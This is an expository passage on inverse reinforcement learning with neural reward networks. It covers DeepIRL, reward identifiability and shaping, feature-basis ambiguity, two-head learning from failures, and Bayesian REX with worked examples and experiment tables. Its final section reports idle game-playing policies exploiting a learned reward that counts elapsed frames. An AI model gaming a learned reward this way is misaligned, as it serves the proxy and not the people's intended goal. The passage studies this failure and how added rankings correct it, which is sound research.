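In both benchmarks, the network still received useful precomputed inputs, such as distances or the colours of neighbouring cells. In a final experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave it only the objects present in each cell, so it had to learn the spatial relations. They used a five-layer network with 3 × 3 filters in the first two layers. It needed more demonstrations, but its performance approached that of the version with precomputed inputs. It could not outperform that version because the simulation calculates the true reward from the precomputed inputs.

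Two successive 3 × 3 filters cover a block of 5 × 5 cells, which is more than enough for Binaryworld. But Objectworld's rule for colour 1 extends three cells from the centre, and the block extends only two. The network could therefore only approximate Objectworld's reward, unless its layers reached further than the paper describes.

These 2015 experiments showed that features could be trained through an IRL objective, but only in small, artificial worlds. Wulfmeier and colleagues expected that learned features would matter more for real images, where preprocessing loses information. They proposed pretraining the network on unlabelled data and using IRL only to refine it, so that fewer demonstrations would be needed.

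*Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepIRL as a baseline for a method that computes the reward from the distance between a state's features and a learned point in a curved space. The method outperformed DeepIRL on a 32 × 32 Objectworld with 50 objects. It also predicted the paths of visitors to a ceramics gallery more accurately, using 15 reward parameters to DeepIRL's 1,601. In the gallery, DeepIRL's fitted reward showed no visible interaction between exhibits, although such interactions are the main reason to prefer a network to a linear reward. The gallery data contained only 18 training and four test trajectories, so this may reflect the shortage of data more than a general weakness of networks.

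### A linear head over flexible features

The three known features of the investment model ruled out a bonus for boom years, but a network that takes productivity as an input can learn that bonus as a feature.

More generally, a linear head over unrestricted features excludes no reward at all. Take any reward function r* and any nonzero weight vector w, and define

φ(s,a) = r*(s,a) · w/|w|².

If the features φ can be any function of state and action, w·φ(s,a) can equal any reward r*(s,a) everywhere, even if w is fixed in advance at a nonzero value. A real network has a limited number of units, but a large enough one can approximate any continuous reward on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. The linear form therefore describes the network's last layer and assumes nothing about the demonstrator.

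If the network takes both the state and the action as input, its features may include shaping terms, such as v(s) minus the discounted expected v(s′). As in the two-state problem, the weight on such a feature has no effect on behaviour, so its gradient is zero apart from sampling noise. Without weight decay, the weight may therefore stay near its random initial value, leaving an arbitrary amount of shaping in the learned reward.

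The choice of inputs, by contrast, can restrict the reward. DeepIRL's reward depends only on the state. According to Kang, such a reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if no non-constant v produces a shaping term that depends on the state alone. In Objectworld, such a term would have to be the same whether the agent stays put or moves to a neighbouring cell, so v would have to be equal in neighbouring cells, and hence across the whole grid. Unlimited data from a soft-optimal demonstrator with a known temperature and discount factor would therefore determine the reward up to a constant, whatever the form of the last layer. The demonstrators in the experiments were not soft-optimal, so the result applies to them only approximately.

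The condition can fail when the agent can't stay where it is. For the chessboard piece that must move at every step, a reward on black squares and an equal penalty on white ones form a shaping term. A convolutional network that receives an image of the board could easily learn square colour as a feature, and the demonstrations would not determine that feature's weight.

### Changing the feature basis

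Even when the data determine the reward, they leave the learned features and weights open. For any invertible matrix A, let φ′ = Aφ and w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

w′·φ′ = wᵀA⁻¹Aφ = wᵀφ = w·φ.

The change does not affect the reward of any state, so it cannot be detected from behaviour. Because A can be any invertible matrix, the new weight vector can be any nonzero vector.

Suppose the features are (x, y) and the weights are (2, −1), so that the reward is 2x − y. Another network might learn the features (x − y, y). With weights (2, 1), its reward is

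2(x − y) + 1·y = 2x − y.

For example, at x = 3 and y = 1, both networks give a reward of 5. But the weight on y is −1 in one network and 1 in the other, even though y is the same feature in both.

The sign changes because a weight measures the effect of raising one feature while holding the others fixed. If y rises by 1 and x stays the same, the reward falls by 1. If y rises by 1 and x − y stays the same, x must rise by 1 too, and the reward rises by 2 − 1 = 1. Both weights are correct for their own list of features. Because the sign depends on which other features are in the list, it doesn't show by itself whether the demonstrator likes or dislikes y.

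With hand-made features, the reader knows what the other features are and can take them into account when interpreting a weight. In a trained network, the other features are usually unnamed outputs of hidden units, so finding one unit that tracks something familiar is not enough to interpret its weight.

### Activation functions, biases and weight decay

Real networks do not allow every change of basis, because the last hidden layer must be able to compute the new features. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so no single unit can produce x − y if y is sometimes larger than x. The units can still be reordered, and they can be rescaled because max(0, 10z) = 10·max(0, z). Tanh units generally cannot be rescaled, but a unit and its weight can still change sign together, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

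Extra layers restore much of the lost freedom. In the Binaryworld example, the four features had weights (1, −3, 3, −1). A second hidden layer can combine them into

t₄ = max(0, u₃ − 2u₄ + u₅) and t₅ = max(0, u₄ − 2u₅ + u₆).

The feature t₄ is 1 when exactly four cells are blue and 0 otherwise, and t₅ does the same for five. The reward is t₄ − t₅, with weights (1, −1). The original four features are never negative, so the second layer could instead pass them through unchanged. Both versions fit the architecture Wulfmeier and colleagues used, which has two hidden layers of ReLU units, and both give the same reward for all 512 colour patterns. The weights 1 and −1 are easy to interpret, but the −3 and 3 in the other version result only from how that network builds its features.

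If the linear head has weights w and a bias b, adding a constant vector c to the features and subtracting w·c from b leaves the reward unchanged. Leaving out the bias prevents this compensation, but it doesn't prevent reordering, rescaling or mixing the features.

Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so networks that compute the same reward can incur different penalties. This fixes the scale of a ReLU unit, because the penalty is smallest when the length of the unit's incoming weight vector equals the absolute value of its outgoing weight. Weight decay does not fix signs in every network. If a linear layer computes the features from x and y, the features (x, −y) with weights (2, 1) give the same reward and the same penalty as (x, y) with weights (2, −1).

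In this linear example, weight decay makes the weights harder to read. Using x and y as features gives a total penalty of 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 7. The smallest possible penalty for the same reward is 2√5, or about 4.5, and in every network that achieves it, all the features are multiples of the reward, 2x − y, so the weights contain no separate information about x and y. Weight decay can also choose between rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, but this choice depends on the penalty rather than the demonstrator.

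### Anchored reward maps

Recent work compares the rewards that the networks compute instead of interpreting their weights. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of the documentation for a software package, points out that networks with different weights can compute the same reward, because units can be reordered or redundant and the weights can move in some directions without effect. For readable weights, the package can regress the learned reward on a supplied list of named features. If the reward is 2x − y, with x and y varying independently, a regression on x and y returns 2 and −1 whichever features the network learned. If the reward is not a weighted sum of the named features, the regression gives only a best approximation, which depends on how much it counts each state and action.

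Reward maps are comparable only after something has removed the shaping ambiguity. Economists often do this with an anchor action, an action a₀ whose reward they set to zero in every state. Kang shows why this is enough. With r(s,a₀) = 0, the formula for a soft-optimal policy becomes

V(s) = γ Σ T(s′|s,a₀) V(s′) − λ log π(a₀|s).

V is the only unknown here, and discounting guarantees a single solution. The formula of Cao and colleagues then uses V to give the reward of every other action. Using an anchor excludes no behaviour, because any reward can be shaped so that the anchor's reward is zero.

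EconIRL's *Neural MCE-IRL* applies this to a network much like DeepIRL's, except that its reward can also depend on the action. In every training round, the software sets the anchor's reward to zero and blocks the gradient for that entry. The ambiguity is exactly potential shaping, and the anchor removes it. The documentation defines the ambiguity too broadly, as any amount that depends only on the state, but behaviour can reveal a bonus for being in a particular state, as in the two-state problem.

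In a simulation with 32 states, three actions and 160,000 observations, the recovered policy differed from the true one by 0.0047 in total variation, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and the normalised error in the reward was 0.044. The learned reward also predicted well after changes to the rewards, the transitions or the available actions, with a regret below 0.002 in each case. The simulated reward followed the anchor convention, so these results show that the estimation works when the anchor is right, but they are not evidence that zero is the right value for a real person's reward.

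Anchoring rewards at the wrong values can lead to wrong predictions, as the courier in the park shows. Suppose we anchor the path from the gate, the step from the corner and the stay at the depot at zero. The observed odds then give the lawn a reward of −0.5, which corresponds to the weights (−0.5, 0), a courier who mildly dislikes grass and doesn't care about arriving. This reward fits every trip even if the real courier dreads the depot. But if a bench is added at the gate, a courier maximising this reward would be indifferent between the bench and the path, whereas one who dreads the depot would stay on the bench. Economists therefore prefer an anchor whose payoff they know. Kang notes that in John Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement and the cost of a new engine is part of the model's specification.

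Statistical estimation also requires specifying which reward is being estimated. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats the reward as partially identified and obtains a unique one under a normalisation. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a reward by least squares and gives finite-sample guarantees for that choice.

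### Guarantees for neural rewards

A separate difficulty is whether training finds the best-fitting reward at all, since the likelihood of a neural reward can have many peaks. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, prove a guarantee for very wide networks of the form

r(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ bⱼ max(0, θⱼ·x),

where x encodes a state and an action and m is the number of hidden units. The algorithm sets each output weight bⱼ to 1 or −1 at random and never changes it. Only the hidden weights θⱼ are trained. The linear head is therefore frozen while the features adapt. This costs little flexibility in a wide network, because a hidden unit can absorb the size of its output weight and both signs are plentiful.

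DeepIRL solves the whole decision problem again after each change to the reward. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm instead alternates one update of a soft Q-function, from which it derives the policy, with one update of the reward. Its step sizes let the policy adapt faster than the reward. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as ε⁻⁸, so an error of 0.1 corresponds to 100 million steps, up to a constant factor.

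The proof shows that, for a fixed policy, the training objective becomes nearly concave in the reward's weights as the network's width m grows, with an error that shrinks as 1/√m. It relies on a wide network behaving almost like a linear model over very many fixed features when its weights are close to their random starting point. The guarantee therefore applies when a neural reward is most like a reward with known features, and it is less informative about networks whose features change a lot during training.

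Zhang and colleagues' final bound limits the gap in likelihood between the learned reward and the true one, assuming that the true reward of one action is already known, as with an anchor. This is weaker than recovering the true reward, which is how they describe their result. A small gap means that the two rewards explain the behaviour about equally well, but the bound does not limit the error in the reward map or constrain individual weights. The stated number of demonstrations also falls with the square of the network's width, so a wide enough network would supposedly need less than one. That number is therefore not a credible guide to how much data to collect.

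The experiments used simulated robots, a single expert trajectory for each task and reward networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learned policy scored 5,075 on the half-cheetah task, where the expert scored 5,098, and 4,920 on the ant task, where the expert scored 5,926. These are good imitation results, but they come from the same environments the expert acted in, so they do not show whether the reward transfers.

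*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives stronger statistical guarantees for a linear head over fixed features. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/n, and so does the excess error in the predicted trajectories. Earlier guarantees for imitation error shrank only as 1/√n, so a hundred times more data reduced the bound by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The analysis measures errors in the weights by their effect on behaviour, so an error that amounts to potential shaping adds nothing to the total.

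These rates hold for hand-made features and for features from a pretrained network, if the features stay fixed while the head is fitted. It is not yet known whether they extend to more general rewards, including networks that are still learning their features.

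## Learning from failure: a convolutional network with two linear heads

DeepIRL works with any differentiable reward network, so the last layer doesn't have to be linear. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) wanted a robot to learn from its own failed attempts as well as from demonstrations, but the algorithm they borrowed for this worked only with rewards that are linear in features. They therefore trained a convolutional network to compute features and applied the linear algorithm to its second-to-last layer.

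### Matching successes and avoiding failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) introduced the borrowed algorithm in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*. Failed demonstrations are often easy to get. People learning to drive produce many, and someone with no skill at steering a robot around people can still demonstrate collisions in a simulator.

The algorithm looks for a policy whose feature expectations match those of the successes and differ from those of the failures. Let m_D and m_F be the average feature counts in the successful and failed demonstrations. Let μ_D(π) and μ_F(π) be the counts that policy π would produce from the starting states of each set. Among policies with μ_D(π) = m_D, the algorithm maximises

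H(π) + θ·z − (λ/2)|θ|², where z = μ_F(π) − m_F.

H(π) is the policy's entropy, θ is a vector that the algorithm also chooses, and λ is now a constant that controls the influence of the failures. For a given policy, the best θ is z/λ, which turns the objective into H(π) + |z|²/(2λ). The objective therefore includes a bonus for the policy's squared distance from the failures, and a smaller λ increases this bonus.

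Shiarlis and colleagues derive a policy that is soft-optimal for the reward (w_D + w_F)·φ, with one weight vector for the successes and one for the failures. Each round updates them as follows:

w_D ← w_D − α(μ_D(π) − m_D)

w_F ← (μ_F(π) − m_F)/λ

If failed trips touch an obstacle 1.2 times on average and the current policy would touch it 0.2 times, the failure weight on touching it becomes −1/λ. The success weights move in small steps of size α, but the failure weights change to their new values all at once, which can make training oscillate. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a large λ, so that failures have little effect at first, and reduce it each round until it reaches a floor.

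Both updates need feature counts and a weight for each, which a general neural reward does not provide. In the conference version of the subgoal paper, which has the same title, Pan and Shen (2018) say they put a linear reward on top of a network because of this restriction to linear rewards.

### The network and one update

The network takes an image of the state as input. It has three convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation (which standardises the layer's outputs) and a ReLU, and then two fully connected layers. The parking task has smaller images, so its network has only two convolutional layers. The first fully connected layer outputs the feature vector φ(s), and the second turns it into a single number, w_D·φ(s). The failure head reads the same feature vector, and the combined reward is

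r(s) = w_D·φ(s) + w_F·φ(s).

The failure head starts at zero. One update then goes as follows:

1. The network computes φ(s) for every state, and the algorithm adds the outputs of the two heads to get r(s).
2. As in DeepIRL, the algorithm finds the soft-optimal policy for r and its expected visits to each state, but it computes the visits twice, from the successes' starting states and from the failures'.
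3. It trains the success head and all the layers below on the differences between the first set of visits and the successful demonstrations.
4. It sets w_F to the policy's expected learned features minus the failures' average learned features, divided by λ.
5. It reduces λ, unless λ has reached its floor.

Step 3 backpropagates the error only through the success head, although the policy responds to both heads, so the feature update does not follow the gradient of the combined reward. Suppose a feature has a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of −3, and the demonstrator visits a cell more often than the model predicts. The reward there should rise, so backpropagation increases the feature, say by 0.1. This raises the success head's output by 0.1 but lowers the failure head's output by 0.3, so the cell's reward falls by 0.2. Later rounds may correct the error.

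### Only the sum of the weights affects behaviour

Both heads use the same features, so the reward is (w_D + w_F)·φ(s). Adding any vector to w_D and subtracting it from w_F leaves the reward and the behaviour unchanged. We therefore cannot recover the separate weights for success and failure from the final reward, even if we know what the features mean.

The training rule does pick one split, but the split depends on λ. Take two features, reaching a target and touching an obstacle, and suppose that total weights of (2, −1) match the successes. From the failures' starting states, the resulting policy reaches the target on 90% of trips and touches the obstacle 0.2 times per trip. The failed trips reach the target 10% of the time and touch the obstacle 1.2 times. The difference in feature counts is (0.8, −1), which gives these weights:

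| λ | Failure weights | Success weights | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, −1) | (1.2, 0) | (2, −1) |
| 0.5 | (1.6, −2) | (0.4, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 0.25 | (3.2, −4) | (−1.2, 3) | (2, −1) |

The combined reward is the same in every row, but in the last row the success head penalises reaching the target and rewards touching the obstacle. Anyone who read that head as a description of what the demonstrator wanted would get both signs wrong.

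The same reasoning shows a limit on what the algorithm can learn from failures. The success weights stop changing only when the policy matches the successes' feature counts. The policy depends only on the sum of the two weight vectors, so that sum must meet the same condition as the single weight vector in maximum entropy IRL. The success weights can offset any failure weights. If both heads use the same fixed features, training can therefore settle on exactly the rewards that the successes alone would allow.

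This conflicts with the claim by Shiarlis and colleagues that failed demonstrations reduce the ambiguity of IRL. Their experiments did show a benefit, though all of them used hand-made features. The largest test fitted 1,401 binary features to 47 trajectories of an expert steering a telepresence robot and 59 deliberately bad trajectories from a simulator. In this test and in two simulated domains, policies learned with failures scored higher on the reward behind the successes than those from ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL. In one example, the learned reward was low around the obstacle, where the baseline's was flat. But the comparisons covered only 30 to 60 iterations, so the gain probably comes from the path training takes rather than from a different final answer. The argument would not apply if the failure head had its own features, which Shiarlis and colleagues allow for but left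 to future work.

In Pan and colleagues' network, the argument applies to the features the network has at the end of training. If training converges, maximum entropy IRL could have fitted the same combined weights to those features from the successes alone. Failures can still influence the features, because the failure head changes the policy and therefore the errors that step 3 sends back through the network.

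### Features that move during training

With hand-made features, a failure weight refers to the same quantity in every round. In the network, step 3 changes the features each round, so failure weights calculated for the old features could penalise something quite different when applied to the new ones.

Recomputing the weights in every round keeps them roughly up to date if the failed trajectories also go through the current network. The pseudocode counts the failures' features before the loop begins, but does not make clear whether to recount them after each update. Without a recount, step 4 would subtract averages of old features from averages of new ones.

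Recomputing the feature counts does not remove the dependence on the basis. Consider a feature that is 1 in cells beside a wall and 0 elsewhere. If the policy visits one such cell per trip and the failed trips visit three, then at λ = 1 the failure weight is −2, and each cell beside a wall loses 2 in reward. Another network could output 10 in those cells and have a success weight one tenth as large, which leaves the success head's reward unchanged. But the feature counts are now 10 and 30, so the failure weight is −20 and each cell loses 200. Rescaling a feature leaves the reward unchanged only if its weight scales inversely, but the rule for w_F scales the failure weight in the same direction as the feature. The strength of the failure signal therefore depends on the arbitrary scale of the network's features, at least until the success weights compensate.

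A similar problem arises in contextual bandits, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses an option and sees its reward. Nabati, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Limited Memory Neural-Linear Bandits with Likelihood Matching*, study methods that use a network's last hidden layer as features for a linear model. These features change after every optimisation step, but linear bandit algorithms assume that they stay the same. One remedy is to store all past data and recompute their features after each round of training. If memory is limited, their method instead adjusts the linear model so that its uncertainty about stored examples is about the same under the new features as under the old ones. It also uses the network's current last-layer weights as the linear model's starting estimate. Pan and colleagues' tasks are small enough for the first remedy, since their algorithm already evaluates the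 network on every state.

### Experiments on subgoals

The experiments tested a way of collecting demonstrations in which a person marks subgoals, states that the agent must pass through to finish the task, such as the exit from a room. The agent first learns a reward from one full demonstration and then attempts each stretch between subgoals. If it takes too many steps, it receives a new demonstration of that stretch only, and its own attempt is added to the set of failures. Pan and Shen allowed 5 steps more than the minimum on easy tasks and 20 more on difficult ones.

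The tasks were navigation on grids of 12, 16 and 32 cells a side and parking a car, where about 5,000 states recorded the car's position and orientation. People chose the subgoals, but Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm generated the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives:

- maximum entropy IRL on demonstrations collected in advance;
- interactive learning without subgoals, where the agent received a full demonstration after each failure;
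- interactive learning with randomly chosen subgoals.

They plotted how many steps the agent needed to complete test tasks against how many demonstration steps it had received. Their method generally needed fewer demonstration steps to reach similar performance, and its routes in the parking task were close to the shortest possible. Random subgoals worked on the 12-cell grid but not on the 16-cell one. On the 32-cell grid, the agent initially took slightly more steps than the one trained without subgoals.

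The comparison with ordinary maximum entropy IRL is weak evidence. Pan and colleagues suggest that this baseline did worse because it had more data and needed more training iterations, but all the methods had the same number. The other two comparisons are better tests of whether the choice of subgoals matters. The results do not isolate the benefit of the split, because all four methods used a deep network and no experiment removed only the failure head or replaced the learned features with fixed ones. They also do not show how accurate the reward was, since many different rewards can lead to a short route.

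Pan and colleagues also argue that states which appear more often in demonstrations will typically have higher rewards, so extra demonstrations should concentrate on subgoals. This does not follow, because if the only way to the goal is through a door, every successful route passes through it even if the door has no reward.

### Later work on failures with learned features

Later methods that learn from failures avoid some of these problems. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives constraints on the reward from failed demonstrations and uses function approximators for both the reward and the policy. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a single reward network by regression, with no separate linear heads. It gives states positive labels in successful trajectories and negative labels in failed ones, with larger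 labels towards the end of a trajectory. The method had the highest average return on seven of eight benchmarks and was 0.01 behind the best on the other.

With unlimited data, regression has a unique best answer, which is the average label of each state. But this average depends on the mix of trajectories. If a state has the label 0.8 in successes and −0.8 in failures, its learned reward is 0 when the two are equally common and 0.4 when successes are three times as common. The learned reward summarises how attempts turned out, which may not be what the demonstrator was maximising.

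In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) use the same sum of two linear heads to infer the reward behind a language model's training. Their formal model applies both heads to frozen text embeddings, so the features are fixed, although the implementation adds a small trainable network. A failure is a pair of texts that the reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The method requires a larger gap between the two scores for these pairs, and the paper proves that this shrinks the set of allowed weights. But doubling all the weights doubles every gap. In the version where every pair must already meet a minimum gap, any reward that met the original requirements will also meet the stricter ones if its weights are scaled up enough, so the change excludes only weights that are too small in scale.

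Patel and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true rewards after removing differences in scale and offset. For the maximum entropy version, this error fell from 0.709 to 0.628 when true toxicity labels identified the failures, but rose to 0.822 when the method identified failures from its own scores. The self-supervised model still became better at telling toxic from non-toxic text, with the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect) rising from 0.885 to 0.922. They describe this version as the most faithful to the true reward, but its error was the highest of the three.

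Imperfect demonstrations can narrow down the reward if the observer knows an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Each limit excludes rewards under which that demonstrator would fall short by more than the limit, so adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of possible rewards. The set is sure to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its limit, on state-action pairs that the others never visited. But no limit can exclude a constant reward, because all behaviour is optimal under it.

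Two heads can also have separate meanings if each has its own training labels. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) trains a shared encoder with one head that estimates a robot's progress and another that predicts whether the attempt will fail. The failure head is not linear in the shared features, because it first predicts the effects of the robot's next actions. The researchers freeze the encoder and both heads while the robot's policy learns from them, then update them with new data. Using the failure score as a penalty raised success from 82% to 91% on inserting a peg and from 88% to 93% on stacking cups, though each figure comes from a single training run. The comparison removed only the penalty and kept the failure head's training, so it supports using failure predictions but does not show that sharing an encoder helps.

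## Bayesian reward extrapolation: frozen features and a distribution over weights

In Pan and colleagues' network, the features kept changing while the algorithm calculated weights for them. Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX) trains the features first, freezes them, and only then infers the weights. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) chose this split in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* because they wanted a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best estimate. Restricting the distribution to the last layer's weights made it practical to compute.

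### Why ordinary Bayesian IRL is slow

Bayesian IRL starts from a prior distribution over rewards, P(R), and updates it with the demonstrations D:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) · P(R).

The result is called the posterior. For the courier in the park, it would spread probability along the whole line of weights that fit the trips. A user could check how a policy would perform under each plausible reward, including the unfavourable ones.

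The posterior has no simple formula, so the usual approach is to sample it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). At each step, the algorithm proposes a small change to the current reward. It accepts the change if the new reward is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the new reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's. Over many steps, the algorithm visits each region of rewards in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

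Every step requires the likelihood P(D|R) of the proposed reward. Bayesian IRL assumes that the demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the value of the action under optimal play and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. To find Q*, the algorithm has to solve the whole decision problem again for each proposed reward. According to Brown and colleagues, a single sample for an Atari game takes more than 10 hours of reinforcement learning on a GPU. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century.

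### Rankings in place of planning

Bayesian REX learns from ranked trajectories. For each ranked pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that trajectory τⱼ is preferred to τᵢ:

exp(βR(τⱼ)) / (exp(βR(τᵢ)) + exp(βR(τⱼ))),

where R(τ) is the undiscounted sum of rewards along the trajectory. With β = 1 and a difference of 2 in total reward, the probability is 88%. The likelihood of a reward is the product of these probabilities over all ranked pairs. Computing it only means adding up rewards along recorded trajectories, so the algorithm needs neither planning nor a simulator.

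Rankings can also distinguish between explanations that behaviour can't. The courier's trips fitted both a dislike of grass, with weights (−1, 5), and a dread of the depot, with weights (0, −5). Suppose the courier instead compares a completed trip along the path with one abandoned at the corner. The completed trip totals 5 under the first weights and −5 under the second, while the abandoned trip totals 0 under both, so a single comparison makes one explanation far more likely. This assumes that the courier ranks trips by total reward and not by something else, such as how competent the trips look.

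Rankings are most useful when they cover both good and bad trajectories. Brown and colleagues tested this in 100 random 6 × 6 gridworlds with four known features, measuring how much value the learned policy lost relative to the optimal policy. With five demonstrations, Bayesian REX lost 0.421 using ranked random walks, while Bayesian IRL lost 0.033 using optimal demonstrations. With ten, both lost about 0.02. When both methods received 30 optimal demonstrations, and Bayesian REX could only rank these above random walks, Bayesian REX lost 0.034 and Bayesian IRL lost 0.006.

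### Pre-training 64 features

For Atari games, the feature extractor takes four successive greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels. It has four convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and outputs 64 numbers, φ(s). The data are 12 games played by partly trained agents, with the score and remaining lives hidden. Brown and colleagues ranked the games by their true scores, which gives 66 pairs.

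A network trained only on 66 comparisons could easily overfit them. Brown and colleagues therefore combined the ranking loss with four others whose labels come from the recordings themselves:

- **Ranking:** predict which of two snippets comes from the better game.
- **Inverse dynamics:** predict the action taken between two successive states, which encourages features that track what the agent controls.
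- **Forward dynamics:** predict the features of later states from the current features and the actions, which requires information about short-term changes.
- **Temporal distance:** predict how many steps separate two states from the same game, which requires a sense of long-term progress.
- **Autoencoder:** reconstruct the frames from φ(s), which encourages the features to retain everything visible.

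Each pre-training task except the autoencoder has only a single layer on top of φ. This encourages the network to store information in a form that the linear head can later use through a weighted sum. After pre-training, the feature extractor is frozen and MCMC changes only w.

### Two savings from a frozen linear reward

With frozen features, the total reward of a trajectory is

R(τ) = Σ w·φ(s) = w·Σ φ(s) = w·Φ_τ,

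where the sums run over the states in the trajectory. The vector Φ_τ doesn't depend on w, so the algorithm computes it once for each demonstration and stores it.

Suppose each of the 12 demonstrations had 1,000 frames. If MCMC could change every layer, each proposal would need 12,000 passes through the network, and 100,000 proposals would need 1.2 billion. With frozen features, the algorithm makes 12,000 passes in total, then 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications per proposal. In general, with m demonstrations of length T, N samples, k features and C operations per network pass, the total number of operations falls from about mTNC to mTC + mkN. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its GPU.

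Linearity also makes policies faster to evaluate. A policy's value under weights w is w·Φ_π, where Φ_π is its undiscounted feature expectation. Brown and colleagues estimated Φ_π from 100 games per policy. If the sampled weight vectors form the rows of a matrix W, the product WΦ_π gives the policy's value under every sampled reward at once. With a nonlinear reward, they would have had to score every frame of those games again for each sample.

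Suppose there are three sampled weight vectors and two policies, with feature expectations (10, −5) and (4, 4):

| Sampled weights | Value of first policy | Value of second policy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 4 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 5.6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 5.6 |

The first policy has the higher average, 5.7 versus 5.1, but the second has the better worst case. With many samples, Brown and colleagues use the 5th percentile of a policy's values as a lower bound, which its true value should exceed with 95% probability if the model is right.

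### Scores on Atari games

Brown and colleagues trained game-playing agents on two rewards, the average of the posterior samples and the most probable sample. They compared the results with T-REX, an earlier method that learns a single reward network from the same rankings. Each score is an average over 30 games:

| Game | Best demonstration | Average reward | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
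| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Agents trained on either reward beat the best demonstration in every game. The choice of reward mattered most in Enduro, a racing game, where the average reward led to a score more than three times as high as the other reward did. These figures do not measure how much the scores would vary if the agents were retrained.

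An ablation shows how much depends on the features. The table gives the better of the two rewards' scores for each set of pre-training losses:

| Game | Ranking loss only | Other four losses only | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,276 | 180 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 410 | 367 | 393 |
| Enduro | 479 | 0 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 675 | 683 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,482 | 396 | 1,119 |

Without the ranking loss, the agents scored below the best demonstration in three of the five games, even though MCMC still used all 66 rankings to choose w. Reweighting the features evidently couldn't make up for the information they lacked.

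Pre-training the features with the ranking loss is likely to make the posterior too confident, because the method uses the same rankings twice. Pre-training shapes the features so that some weighted sum fits the rankings, and MCMC then reuses the rankings as if they were new evidence about w. The first version of the method, in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), used 65 features trained on the ranking loss alone. Its posterior was less useful for ranking policies in some games, and Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted the rankings.

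Brown and colleagues also plotted the 64 features during play. In Enduro, some rose when the agent overtook a car and others fell when a car overtook the agent, which matches how the game awards points. In Space Invaders, the autoencoder's reconstructions showed the enemy ships but not the player's own, although the features may still have encoded its position. In Breakout, breaking a brick often caused a small spike, and many features changed steadily as the game went on.

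### Policies that do nothing

Clock-like features are risky because better players usually survive longer. A reward that pays for elapsed time can fit the rankings well, and a policy that stalls can then exploit it. Brown and colleagues tested this with an idle policy that never acts, which in Breakout means never releasing the ball. They compared it with policies A to D, taken from successive stages of training on the true score:

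| Game | Policy | True score | Predicted mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| Beam Rider | D | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1557.1 |
| Breakout | A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout | D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Breakout | Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | A | 339 | 24.3 | 10.8 |
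| Seaquest | D | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 0 | 2471.6 | 842.5 |

In all three games, the idle policy's predicted mean is higher than D's. In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile makes the idle policy easy to identify as bad. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues describe the idle policy as high-risk, but its 5th percentile is above that of policy A, which scores some points. The best-playing policy in Breakout has the lowest 5th percentile, probably because the demonstrations never showed hits on the upper rows of bricks. A cautious user who relied on the bound would have rejected that policy and chosen D, which scores about a tenth as much.

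In Seaquest, the bound fails completely because the average learned reward is little more than a count of frames. The predicted mean divided by game length is about 0.025 per frame for both policy D and the idle policy, even though the idle policy's games last 44 times as long.

Adding rankings fixed both failures. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added a game played by the idle policy, ranked below all the demonstrations, and a game played by the policy trained on the most probable reward, ranked above them. The 5th percentile became −13.5 for the idle policy and 289.1 for the trained policy. In Seaquest, adding a single ranked segment of idle play lowered the idle policy's 5th percentile to −578.2. However, someone must already suspect the exploit to add such a ranking.

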